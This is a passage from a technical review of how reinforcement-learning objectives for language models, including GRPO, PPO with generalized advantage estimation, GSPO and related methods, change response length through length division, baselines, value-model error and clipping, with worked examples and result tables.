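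If response probabilities can move freely, the exact gradient increases length overall when correct responses have a higher mean length than incorrect ones, while length division does so when correct responses have a lower mean of 1/T. The two methods can disagree when some incorrect responses are very short, because these dominate the mean of 1/T. In the previous section's example, correct responses had 500 tokens and incorrect ones had 100 or 1,000. The incorrect responses were longer on average, but their mean of 1/T was 0.0055, compared with 0.002 for the correct ones, so length division lengthened responses.

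### How the update can lower success

The success rate rises in this example. Schwab proves that it can't fall when each response is always right or always wrong and all probabilities can move freely. Language models don't meet the second condition, because the same weights produce every response.

The success rate can fall even in a model with a separate adjustable score for each response, if training takes ordinary gradient steps on those scores. Such a step raises the score of a reinforced response and lowers the others in proportion to their probability. In Schwab's example from the first section, a 100-token failure and a one-token success each have a probability of 10%, and a 100-token success has 80%. The average update raises the short success's score by 0.0090 and lowers the failure's by 0.0019, but it lowers the long success's by 0.0071 because that response is so common. The long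 success loses probability, 82% of it to the short success and 18% to the failure, so the success rate falls.

This reversal requires large differences in length. With these probabilities, the long responses must be more than about 33 times as long as the short success. Schwab also checked 1,176 combinations of the three probabilities. None of the updates lowered success at a length ratio of 10, but three did at a ratio of 20, and 156 (13%) did at a ratio of 100. The reversal also requires lengths to vary among the correct responses or among the incorrect ones. A difference in average length between the two groups isn't enough.

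An update that lowers success at first can still lead to a better policy later. Schwab simulated a small decision process whose paths took between 1 and 150 steps. The initial policy had a mean reward of 0.855. After 512 samples, length division had lowered the mean reward by 0.004, while the undivided update had raised it by 0.021. After 8,192 samples, the mean reward was 0.971 with length division and 0.955 without it. Replacing the shared baseline with an exact one for each type of prompt changed almost nothing. Schwab designed the process to show this reversal, so we can't infer from it how often a real model would lose accuracy this way.

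### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Researchers disagree about which weighting is unbiased partly because they use "unbiased" in two senses. Liu, Chen and colleagues call an update unbiased if its average equals the gradient of expected reward, up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues instead call a weighting biased if a response's length affects how much influence it has.

These standards conflict because the exact gradient sums over tokens, which gives long responses more influence. Ding, Zhang and colleagues addressed this conflict in July 2026 in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. Schwab adds that a biased update can still raise expected reward.

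A simple case shows why no weighting by length can meet both standards. If only one possible response earns a reward and there is no baseline, the exact gradient comes entirely from that response, and a length weight scales the whole gradient. Any response could be the one that earns the reward, so the weight must be the same for all responses to scale the gradient by the same factor in every case. But equal weights leave long responses with more influence.

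Weights that depend on correctness are less restricted. If all correct responses to a prompt share one weight and all incorrect ones share another, Schwab's formulas imply that the average update still points in the exact direction. Making correct responses as a class more likely has the same average effect as making incorrect ones less likely, so the balance between the two weights affects only the size of the update.

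### Token aggregation

DAPO, a widely used extension of GRPO, replaced length division with token aggregation. For one group, its objective is

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ) Aᵢ), where N = Σᵢ Tᵢ

Every token gets its response's full advantage, so the relative weights within a group are the same as in the exact gradient. The only difference is that N depends on the sampled lengths, so a long response increases N and slightly reduces the weight of its own tokens. In a group of 16 where the other 15 responses average 280 tokens, N is 4,300 if the last response has 100 tokens and 5,200 if it has 1,000. Each of that response's tokens has 17% less weight in the second case. Dividing by response length would reduce the weight by 90%. If N covers a whole batch instead of one group, the effect nearly disappears.

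Huang and colleagues object to token aggregation for another reason, which they call sign-length coupling. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but token aggregation multiplies each advantage by its response's token count. If incorrect responses average 1,000 tokens and correct ones average 500, the incorrect ones have twice the total weight.

The exact gradient has the same imbalance. Since the balance between correct and incorrect responses doesn't change the average direction, the coupling can't by itself make responses longer or shorter on average. But it can make the update noisier, and it can interact with clipping once the policy has moved away from the one that produced the responses.

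As evidence of harm, Huang and colleagues report that the loss of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed far above zero under token aggregation but close to zero under length division. However, before the first update on a batch, the loss under token aggregation equals −Σᵢ AᵢTᵢ / N, which is positive whenever incorrect responses are longer than correct ones. The higher loss therefore confirms the difference in length, but it doesn't show that the gradient points in a worse direction.

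Balanced Aggregation averages the token losses separately for correct and incorrect responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in its class. This gives the two classes equal total weight without dividing each response's loss by its own length. With many responses of both kinds, the average update for a prompt points in almost the same direction as the exact policy gradient. But if only one response in a group is correct, the method divides that response's loss by its own length, as standard GRPO does.

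The researchers trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Training problems | Length division | Token aggregation | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
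| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation scored highest in three of the four settings, but in two of those it led by only 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues argue that token aggregation works better when response lengths vary widely, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They expect length division to work better when lengths vary little but incorrect responses are much longer than correct ones, as with Qwen3-1.7B. The final accuracies fit this account in three of the four settings.

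It may also explain why Nohara and colleagues found length division unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses varied widely in length early in training.

### Undivided losses are noisier

The simplest way to keep the exact gradient direction is to divide every response's loss by the same constant, as Dr. GRPO does. The updates are noisy, however, because each one uses a small sample of responses and long responses have noisier gradients. *VL Norm* tested how noise varies with length by sampling 128 of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to one mathematics question. The squared distance of a response's gradient from the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to the response's length, as it would if the noise were uncorrelated between tokens.

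Under this assumption, the paper derives the noise of each method relative to the size of its average update. For G responses with lengths Tᵢ, the relative noise is proportional to

- 1 / √(Σᵢ 1/Tᵢ) with length division
- √(Σᵢ Tᵢ) / G with token aggregation or a constant divisor

For eight responses of 100 tokens and two of 1,000, these expressions come to 3.5 and 5.3. Without length division, training would need about 2.3 times as many responses to reach the same relative noise.

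VL Norm is designed to keep the gradient unbiased and its noise low. It weights each response by 1/Tᵢ, then rescales the weights in each group so that they add up to a fixed number. The rescaling prevents updates from shrinking as responses grow, as they do with standard length division. A parameter can reduce the discount for long responses.

The paper calls the result unbiased, but its proof treats every response's gradient as a noisy measurement of the same quantity, whatever the response's length. This holds on average over all lengths, but usually not at a given length. In the worked example, short responses have an average advantage of +0.08 and long ones −0.32. The exact gradient shortens responses because of this difference, and giving long responses less weight reduces the difference's effect. With the full discount, VL Norm multiplies each group's length-divided update by a single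 number, so it corrects the update's size but not the distortion in its direction.

Lower noise may still be worth some distortion. *VL Norm* compared the weightings on the Countdown puzzle and on mathematics problems, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. All runs divided advantages by the standard deviation. The table gives the average of the best accuracies in the four settings.

| Weighting | Accuracy |
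|---|---|
| Constant divisor | 66.2% |
| Token aggregation | 67.2% |
| Length division | 68.0% |
| VL Norm, full discount | 69.1% |

The two methods with less predicted noise did better. Giving long responses less weight didn't keep responses from getting longer. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with VL Norm, its responses lengthened sharply around steps 300 and 400, as its accuracy improved. The timing suggests that longer reasoning was useful, but it doesn't show which change caused the other.

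Length division doesn't always limit the influence of long responses, either. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes a loss in which the token gradients are multiplied by a quantity that contains a KL term summed over tokens. The upper limit on a response's gradient can still grow in proportion to the response's length after length division, and with the square of the length without it. When the policy in training is identical to the one that produced the response, the KL term is zero and the limit with length division doesn't depend on length.

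### Weighting the baseline instead

Another way to reduce noise is to change the baseline without changing the responses' weights. Since a prompt's baseline doesn't affect the average update in an undivided loss, developers can choose the one that makes the update least noisy. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives this baseline as an average reward, with each response weighted by the squared size of its gradient.

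Computing that size for every response is expensive. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, simplify the formula by assuming that token gradients are of similar size and point in unrelated directions. The squared size is then proportional to length, and the best baseline is

b = Σᵢ TᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ Tᵢ

In the worked example, this length-weighted baseline is 0.41 instead of 0.62, because long responses are usually wrong. Under the same assumption, this baseline reduces the mean squared size of a response's gradient by about 15%. If token gradients within a response tend to point the same way, the squared size grows faster than length, and the baseline should give long responses even more weight.

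The length-weighted baseline also removes sign-length coupling. Suppose a group has one correct response of 1,000 tokens and three incorrect ones of 100 tokens each. The baseline is 1,000/1,300 = 0.77, so the advantage is +0.23 for the correct response and −0.77 for each incorrect one. Multiplying each advantage by the response's token count gives +231 for the correct response and a total of −231 for the three incorrect ones.

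When rewards are 0 or 1 and clipping has not taken effect, an undivided loss with this baseline gives the tokens in a group the same relative weights as Balanced Aggregation. Although the first method changes the baseline and Balanced Aggregation changes the averaging, their weights differ only in how much each group counts.

They also share a flaw in small groups. The long correct response would have an advantage of +0.75 with an ordinary mean as the baseline, but it has only +0.23 with the length-weighted baseline, because its own reward and length largely determine that baseline. Computing the baseline from the other responses in the group would avoid this.

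Hao and colleagues compared their baseline with GRPO's advantages, using eight responses per prompt and one update per batch. Accuracy on a single attempt was nearly the same, at 68.5% and 68.0% on AIME 2024, and 50.0% and 50.2% on AIME 2025. With 16 attempts per problem, their method solved 85.3% of AIME 2025 and GRPO solved 81.3%. This is weak evidence for the baseline itself, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and GRPO also divided its advantages by the standard deviation.

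A length-weighted baseline is neutral only when the loss is not divided by response length. With that division, a lower baseline favors shorter responses. The table shows how mean length changes in the worked example when the loss is divided by length, for three baselines.

| Baseline | Value | Change in mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward weighted by length | 0.41 | −0.428 |
| Ordinary average reward | 0.62 | −0.161 |
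| Average reward weighted by 1/length | 0.69 | −0.070 |

With a baseline above 0.74, the update would lengthen responses even though short ones are more often correct. Schwab shows that with the third baseline, a length-divided update follows the exact gradient of a different goal, the average reward with each response weighted in proportion to 1/T. With the ordinary average reward as the baseline, the update is generally not the gradient of any fixed goal.

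Length-weighted baselines are also in commercial use. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that it has used one since its earlier model SWE-1.6 and that the baseline "significantly stabilizes training". SWE-2's reward also subtracts a penalty for the cost of each rollout, so changes in its response length wouldn't show the effect of the baseline alone.

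The baseline evidently didn't keep length stable. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), released two months later, reports that swings in rollout length had often destabilized the company's earlier training. The company changed the training algorithm to control rollout length, which let it train reliably on tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours.

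## Why does PPO lengthen answers to problems the model never solves?

GRPO takes its baseline from the rewards in each group, but PPO relies on a value model whose predictions can be wrong. To study how PPO affects response length when a model always fails, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in many attempts. A correct boxed answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer earned −1. The reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, yet responses grew steadily longer while the PPO loss fell.

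If every response earns the same reward, the exact gradient is zero, so this growth in length was optimizer-driven. Fatemi and colleagues trace it to how PPO computes advantages.

### How PPO assigns credit to each token

Let Vₜ be the value model's prediction just before token t, and r the reward at the end. Each token changes the prediction by

δₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ, or r − Vₜ if token t is the last one

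This change is the token's surprise. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* to train simulated robots, adds up the surprises from token t onward:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

If the decay parameter λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is r − Vₜ, the reward minus a baseline. A smaller λ reduces noise by giving less weight to distant surprises. But Schulman and colleagues show that it biases the update whenever the value model is inaccurate, while λ = 1 causes no such bias however bad the predictions are. Many PPO setups use λ = 0.95, which gives the surprise at the last token a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier.

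### The argument from the loss

Fatemi and colleagues add up the advantages of all tokens in a response. The surprise at the last token, r − V_T, contributes to every token's advantage with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, which total about 1/(1 − λ) in a long response. With λ = 0.95 this total is 20, whatever the length. Their PPO loss averages over the T tokens, so it is roughly

loss ≈ −(r − V_T) / (T(1 − λ))

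If a wrong answer gets a reward of −0.5 and the value model predicts 0, the loss is 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000, so the longer response has the lower loss. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the losses are −0.2 and −0.02, so the shorter response has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long responses when rewards are negative and short ones when they are positive. With λ = 1, the main term of the loss no longer depends on length.

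The formula leaves out the surprises before the last token, which can matter in long responses. For 10,000 tokens the main term is only 0.001, and a drift of 0.00005 per token in the predictions could cancel it. These small changes add up to the difference between the last prediction and the first, so if the predictions change little over the first hundred tokens or so, the average advantage is about 20 × (r − V₁)/T. The average therefore depends on whether the value model is too optimistic at the start of the response.

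### Why a falling loss doesn't explain the growth

A lower loss on longer responses does not show that the gradient lengthens them. The optimizer can only change the probabilities of tokens in responses the policy has already written, and PPO makes the tokens of a long failed response less likely too, just by a smaller amount. The observed correlation is also consistent with other causes, because dividing by the response length T would have lowered the loss whatever made the responses longer.

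GRPO is a counterexample to the argument. All tokens in a response share one advantage A, so before the first update on a batch their average loss is −A at any length. Judged by the loss alone, length makes no difference, but the policy changes according to the gradient, and length division gives each token of a long response a smaller gradient. Fatemi and colleagues object to Liu, Chen and colleagues' account of length division on similar grounds, because the sum over tokens grows along with the divisor. That is true of the loss, but the gradient on each token is still smaller in a longer response.

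PPO does lengthen answers to these problems if the value model's error is the same at every token. Suppose the reward is always −0.5, the value model always predicts 0, and λ is 0.95. The stop token then has an advantage of −0.5, while a token 20 positions earlier has an advantage of −0.18, and one 100 positions earlier has −0.003. If the policy stops with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each position, continuing has an average advantage of only −0.009. Because this is higher than the advantage of stopping, the update makes stopping less likely at each position.

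Delaying the end of the response shrinks the penalty that reaches the current token. This fits Schulman and colleagues' interpretation of λ as an additional discount on future rewards. The effect doesn't require dividing by response length, and it disappears at λ = 1, where stopping and continuing both have an advantage of −0.5. If the reward is always higher than predicted, the update instead makes stopping more likely.

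### What a baseline that is too high does

Length division can lengthen responses even at λ = 1 because, as the previous section showed, it favors longer responses when the baseline is too high. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* finds that a fixed error in an estimated baseline can shift the mean of 1/T even if all the responses come from the current policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and each is equally likely. Neither solves the problem, but the value model predicts a 20% chance of success, so both have an advantage of −0.2. If the probabilities can move freely, a very small step has these effects per unit of step size.

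| Length | Probability | Weight per token | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | −0.0020 | −0.00045 |
| 1,000 | 50% | −0.0002 | +0.00045 |

Both weights are negative, but probabilities must add up to 1, so the response that is pushed down less gains the probability that the other loses. The mean length changes by 0.00045 × 900 = +0.405, in the same relative units as the previous section's worked example, where the reward term changed it by −0.472. A moderate error in the baseline can therefore change the mean length by a similar amount to the reward term.

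The result also holds when the probabilities of different responses can't move independently, as in a policy that stops after each token with probability q = 1/500. As in the analysis of DPO, the log-probability of a T-token response changes by 1 − qT per unit of the log-odds of stopping. Dividing by T and averaging gives (mean of 1/T) − q, which is about 0.0125 − 0.002 = 0.0105. Multiplying this by the advantage of −0.2 gives a negative update, which lowers the odds of stopping. Without length division, the average is zero because the mean length is 1/q.

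### Can the value model stay wrong?

Both effects depend on an inaccurate value model. If the value model learned to predict the constant reward of −0.5 everywhere, advantages would be zero and length would not grow. A constant reward should be easy to learn. Fatemi and colleagues assume that predictions stay between 0 and the actual reward. They argue that the value model starts near 0 and that a penalty for departing from its previous predictions limits how much it changes. But those previous predictions are also updated at every step, so the penalty slows learning but doesn't stop it.

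The decay parameter λ is a better explanation. PPO usually trains the value model toward its old prediction plus the estimated advantage. With λ = 0.95, a token 100 positions before the end receives only 0.6% of the correction from the final reward, so the value model learns its early predictions almost entirely from its own later ones. It may learn that a boxed answer leads to a reward of −0.5 while still predicting 0 during the reasoning. The tokens that begin the final answer would then get a negative advantage, and training would still discourage the policy from finishing.

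A run with λ = 1 could have tested this. Fatemi and colleagues did one on four olympiad problems, again with a constant reward of −0.5, but the value targets began to grow exponentially around step 100. They attribute the instability to λ = 1. However, when the only reward comes at the end, λ = 1 makes every value target equal to that reward, so something else must have contributed, such as a KL penalty added to each token's reward.

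### Why GRPO learns nothing from these problems

When every response in a GRPO group fails, each reward equals the group's mean, so all advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. A problem the model never solves therefore can't lengthen responses through that gradient. Even if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response.

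Fatemi and colleagues confirmed this by training the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems. The policy loss stayed at zero, and the shortest responses soon fell below 80 tokens. They attribute this collapse to the KL penalty, the only part of the loss that still had an effect.

They also argue that GRPO lengthens responses whenever an advantage is negative, because making the stop token less likely then reduces the loss, but this argument holds the other tokens fixed. The update also makes every decision to continue less likely, and a long response contains many of those. In the policy with a constant stopping probability, a negative advantage therefore lowers the odds of stopping if the response is shorter than average and raises them if it is longer.

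### Training on problems the model can solve

Fatemi and colleagues propose training first on hard problems, which improve the model's reasoning and lengthen its responses, and then on problems it solves at least occasionally, which make its responses concise. They suggest that the extra text from the first phase sometimes leads to a correct answer by chance, which training then reinforces.

In the second phase, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were trained with PPO on eight difficult MATH problems for fewer than 60 steps. The table gives accuracy and mean response length in tokens before and after this training.

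| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 1.5B | AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| 1.5B | MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |
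| 7B | AMC 2023 | 89.4% | 88.1% | 5,674 | 3,220 |
| 7B | MMLU-STEM | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1,093 | 701 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, responses became 54% shorter for the smaller model and 40% shorter for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of large gains on MMLU-STEM; accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on every mathematics benchmark. The researchers chose checkpoints that combined short responses with reasonable accuracy, so the trade-off looks better than it would at an arbitrary stopping point.

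This phase used the publicly released models, not the one that had grown verbose on unsolvable problems, so no experiment shows PPO lengthening a model's responses and then shortening them again.

The shorter responses fit the prediction for positive rewards, but responses can also shorten without generalized advantage estimation. Before this training, the smaller model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519, so the reward itself may have favored shorter responses. In another experiment, the researchers trained on sets of four AIME problems with average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose in all three sets, under GRPO as well as PPO. They also became shorter under PPO with λ = 1 on four solvable MATH problems, though this took many more steps.

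### When the value model is too pessimistic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that PPO could also make responses much shorter. They trained a model that already wrote long reasoning and rewarded it using a rule-based check of its answers. Response length and AIME accuracy both dropped sharply at the start of training. Following the exact gradient should not have reduced accuracy, so the shortening was probably optimizer-driven.

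Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the common practice of initializing the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a value model, it therefore predicts values that are too low early in a response and rise as the response nears completion. PPO treats each rise as a better-than-expected result, which inflates the advantages of early tokens the most. They infer that the policy favors early tokens and therefore writes shorter responses.

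When the value model's prediction is too low, the stop token gets credit for the whole positive error at once, while continuing spreads that error over later tokens, where λ discounts most of it. This reconciles the result with that of Fatemi and colleagues, because responses lengthen when the value model is too optimistic and shorten when it is too pessimistic.

To fix this, Yuan and colleagues trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy before starting PPO, and used λ = 1 for the value model's targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy. Together, the changes raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. They argue that the smaller λ for the policy adds no bias, whatever the value model predicts. But their proof shows only that the prediction at the current token adds no bias. Predictions at later tokens also enter the estimate, so an inaccurate value model still biases it, as Schulman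 and colleagues showed.

### Adapting λ to response length

*VAPO* (2025), from the company ByteDance, extends this method by choosing the policy's λ separately for each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × T)

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The final reward then influences about the same fraction of a response at any length, rather than mainly the last few dozen tokens. The table shows how removing parts of the method affected the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

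| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| Without value-model pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Responses grew longer during training under VAPO than under DAPO, which has no value model. The methods differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive λ. The formula for λ is a heuristic, and *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) calls for work on deriving an optimal rule.

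VAPO sets λ so that 1/(1 − λ) equals 0.05 × T, which cancels the T in Fatemi and colleagues' formula. Based on the loss alone, PPO with this λ would not favor longer or shorter responses. But the stop token still receives the full final surprise, while a token halfway through the response receives less than 0.01% of it, so an inaccurate value model can still change the odds of stopping. The run without value-model pretraining supports this. It kept the adaptive λ but collapsed in the same way as ordinary PPO, whose responses shrank until the model answered without reasoning.

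## How do clipping and importance ratios change response length?

Sampling responses is slow, so developers often collect a large batch, split it into mini-batches and make one update with each. From the second update on, the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy, and some have become more or less likely since they were sampled.

Importance sampling corrects for this change. If a response has become twice as likely, new samples would contain it twice as often, so the update should count it twice. The exact weight for a response of T tokens is the product of its token ratios,

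W = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

where ρₜ is the token's probability ratio, as in PPO and GRPO. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), W makes the update unbiased but noisy, because small changes multiply over the whole response. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone, which is less noisy but biased. It then clips tokens whose ratios have already moved far enough in the intended direction.

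### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that token ratios add noise that builds up in long responses. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per response:

s = W^(1/T)

W is the product of the token ratios, and s is their geometric mean. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, W is 2.7 but s is only 1.001.

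GSPO's objective doesn't explicitly divide by length, but its gradient does, because log s is log W divided by T. Without clipping, the gradient for one group is

(1/G) Σᵢ sᵢ (Aᵢ/Tᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of response i)

On the first update, every ratio is 1 and GSPO's gradient is identical to GRPO's. They differ only on later updates, when GSPO gives all tokens in a response the same ratio and clips the response as a whole. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that once that ratio, s, passes its limit, the update drops every token in the response, including those whose probabilities have barely changed.

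Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's clipping limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet trained more efficiently. GSPO's importance ratio s is so close to 1 that multiplying by it should hardly matter, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that GSPO's learning curves mostly overlapped with and without the multiplication. If GRPO and GSPO produce responses of different lengths, it is probably because clipping removes different tokens and responses from the update.

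### Longer under GRPO, shorter under GSPO

In vision-language runs by Liu, Yin and colleagues, responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Both runs trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on the same data with the same reward, which included a small penalty for responses close to the token limit.

The paper gives a single pair of clipping limits, 0.002 below 1 and 0.0025 above it, and it is unclear whether the GRPO run used them too. They suit GSPO but are about a hundred times tighter than usual for GRPO's token ratios, so a GRPO run that used them would not be typical.

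Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute GSPO's shrinking responses to clipping that removes more incorrect responses than correct ones. In their explanation, dividing by length then favors short correct answers. They expect this imbalance because GSPO clips far more than GRPO, and its lower limit, where incorrect responses are clipped, is closer to 1 than the upper limit, where correct responses are clipped.

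The direction of this effect is plausible. Suppose success doesn't depend on length, so positive and negative advantages cancel at every length. Removing some incorrect responses then leaves a positive average advantage, as a baseline that is too low would. An earlier section showed that such a baseline shortens responses under length division and has no average effect on length without length division.

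But the researchers did not report how many correct and incorrect responses clipping removed, and the imbalance may have been small. Another study, described below, measured the spread of ratios on a different model. With that spread, limits of 0.002 and 0.0025 would remove roughly 5% of correct responses and 9% of incorrect ones at 400 tokens. If half of the responses are correct, this has the same effect as setting the baseline about one percentage point too low. The imbalance could have been larger in these runs, which made eight updates per batch, compared with four in the other study.

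The explanation also doesn't account for the growth under GRPO, which may have been reward-driven. GSPO doesn't always shorten responses either, since they grew when the researchers added mathematics problems to the training data.

### Removing length division from GSPO

To correct the bias, Liu, Yin and colleagues multiply each response's term in the objective by its length. The resulting method, LUSPO, has the gradient

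(1/G) Σᵢ sᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of response i)

The table compares the two losses on text-only models. Lengths are averages in tokens on a validation set.

| Model | Loss | Length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

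LUSPO's responses were 51% and 63% longer, and its accuracy was higher. On the vision-language model, LUSPO prevented the collapse in length. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 45.6%, compared with 43.6% for GSPO and 44.0% for GRPO.

Multiplying by length also makes the gradients hundreds or thousands of times larger, but this should matter little because AdamW rescales its steps. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that a factor common to all rewards cancels out almost completely when there is no KL penalty, and the same reasoning applies to a factor common to the whole gradient. LUSPO's effect therefore probably comes from how it weights long responses relative to short ones.

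The results are good evidence that length division kept GSPO's responses short. Responses also grew more without the division in *Ring-Zero*, although under GRPO the division has a reputation for making them longer. Because LUSPO keeps GSPO's clipping, comparing the two doesn't test whether clipping removed too many incorrect responses. Counting the correct and incorrect responses that were clipped would test this directly, as would a GSPO run with clipping limits adjusted to remove equal shares of both.

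### Why fixed limits treat lengths unequally

Clipping can also depend on length itself. The log of W is a sum of one small change per token, and these changes partly cancel. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the spread of such a sum should grow with the square root of length. Across 217,454 responses, the measured standard deviation was about 0.0304 × √T, where T is the number of tokens. Within one standard deviation, W ranges from 0.74 to 1.36 for a 100-token response and from 0.05 to 21 for a 10,000-token one.

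Fixed limits on a whole response's importance ratio W exclude long responses more often, because the spread of log W grows with response length T. GSPO divides log W by T, which makes the spread shrink as responses grow, so fixed limits exclude short responses more often. Mao and colleagues propose FSPO, which clips log W at limits that widen with √T.

The table shows the share of responses outside the limits, calculated with their formulas. The upper limits are 1.667 on W, as in their baseline run, and 1.0004 for GSPO, from Zheng and colleagues. The lower limits are assumed to match. Clipping would remove roughly half of these responses, because only one limit applies to each response, depending on the sign of its advantage.

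| Response length | Fixed limits on W | GSPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 68% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 19% | 32% |

Training runs with Qwen3-8B-Base showed the same pattern. Clipping was more frequent for longer responses under fixed limits on W, less frequent for them under GSPO, and nearly constant across lengths under FSPO.

Response length also differed. With fixed limits on W, responses grew early and later became extremely long, and much of the added text was filler. Mao and colleagues suggest that clipping removed long incorrect responses, so the model no longer learned to avoid them. Clipping also removes long correct responses, so this explanation works only if long responses are mostly wrong. Clipping would then remove more of the training signal that discourages length than of the signal that encourages it.

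By the same reasoning, GSPO's pressure toward short answers should weaken somewhat if those answers are mostly right. Yet its responses lengthened slowly, especially with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so unequal clipping alone doesn't explain why they were short.

FSPO reached the highest average accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model, at 49.8%, compared with 47.0% to 47.8% for GSPO, GRPO and fixed limits on W. It also kept responses at a moderate length. Much wider fixed limits on W did not improve accuracy, so FSPO's advantage didn't come simply from tolerating larger changes in long responses.

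### How much weight should older responses get?

GSPO clips short responses more often, and it also discards information about how much a response's probability has changed. *VESPO* (2026) points out that two responses with the same average change per token receive the same weight, whatever their lengths. If each token becomes 1% less likely, s is 0.99 for both a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response, although the first is about 37% as likely as before and the second about 0.004% as likely. VESPO replaces clipping with a smooth function of W that approaches zero for responses that have become much less likely.

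*ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) argues that VESPO suppresses correct responses just when the policy is becoming less likely to produce them. ReSPO gives these responses more weight instead. A correct response that has become 14% as likely as before gets a weight of 1.35 under ReSPO and 0.25 under VESPO. For incorrect responses, both methods reduce the weight to zero when the importance ratio is extremely low or extremely high.

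To measure how response length relates to W, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 32 updates per batch. The table gives the mean length, in tokens, of responses with a positive advantage. It omits the most extreme values of W, which were rare.

| W | ReSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007–0.14 | 1,501 | 1,085 |
| 0.14–0.37 | 1,199 | 957 |
| 0.37–0.61 | 1,090 | 861 |
| 0.61–1 | 885 | 759 |
| 1–1.65 | 994 | 840 |
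| 1.65–2.7 | 1,042 | 878 |
| 2.7–7.4 | 1,202 | 981 |
| 7.4–148 | 1,835 | 1,259 |

Chen, Ban and Hsieh emphasize that long responses tend to become less likely. But the responses that had become much more likely were also long, which fits the finding that the spread of log W grows with length.

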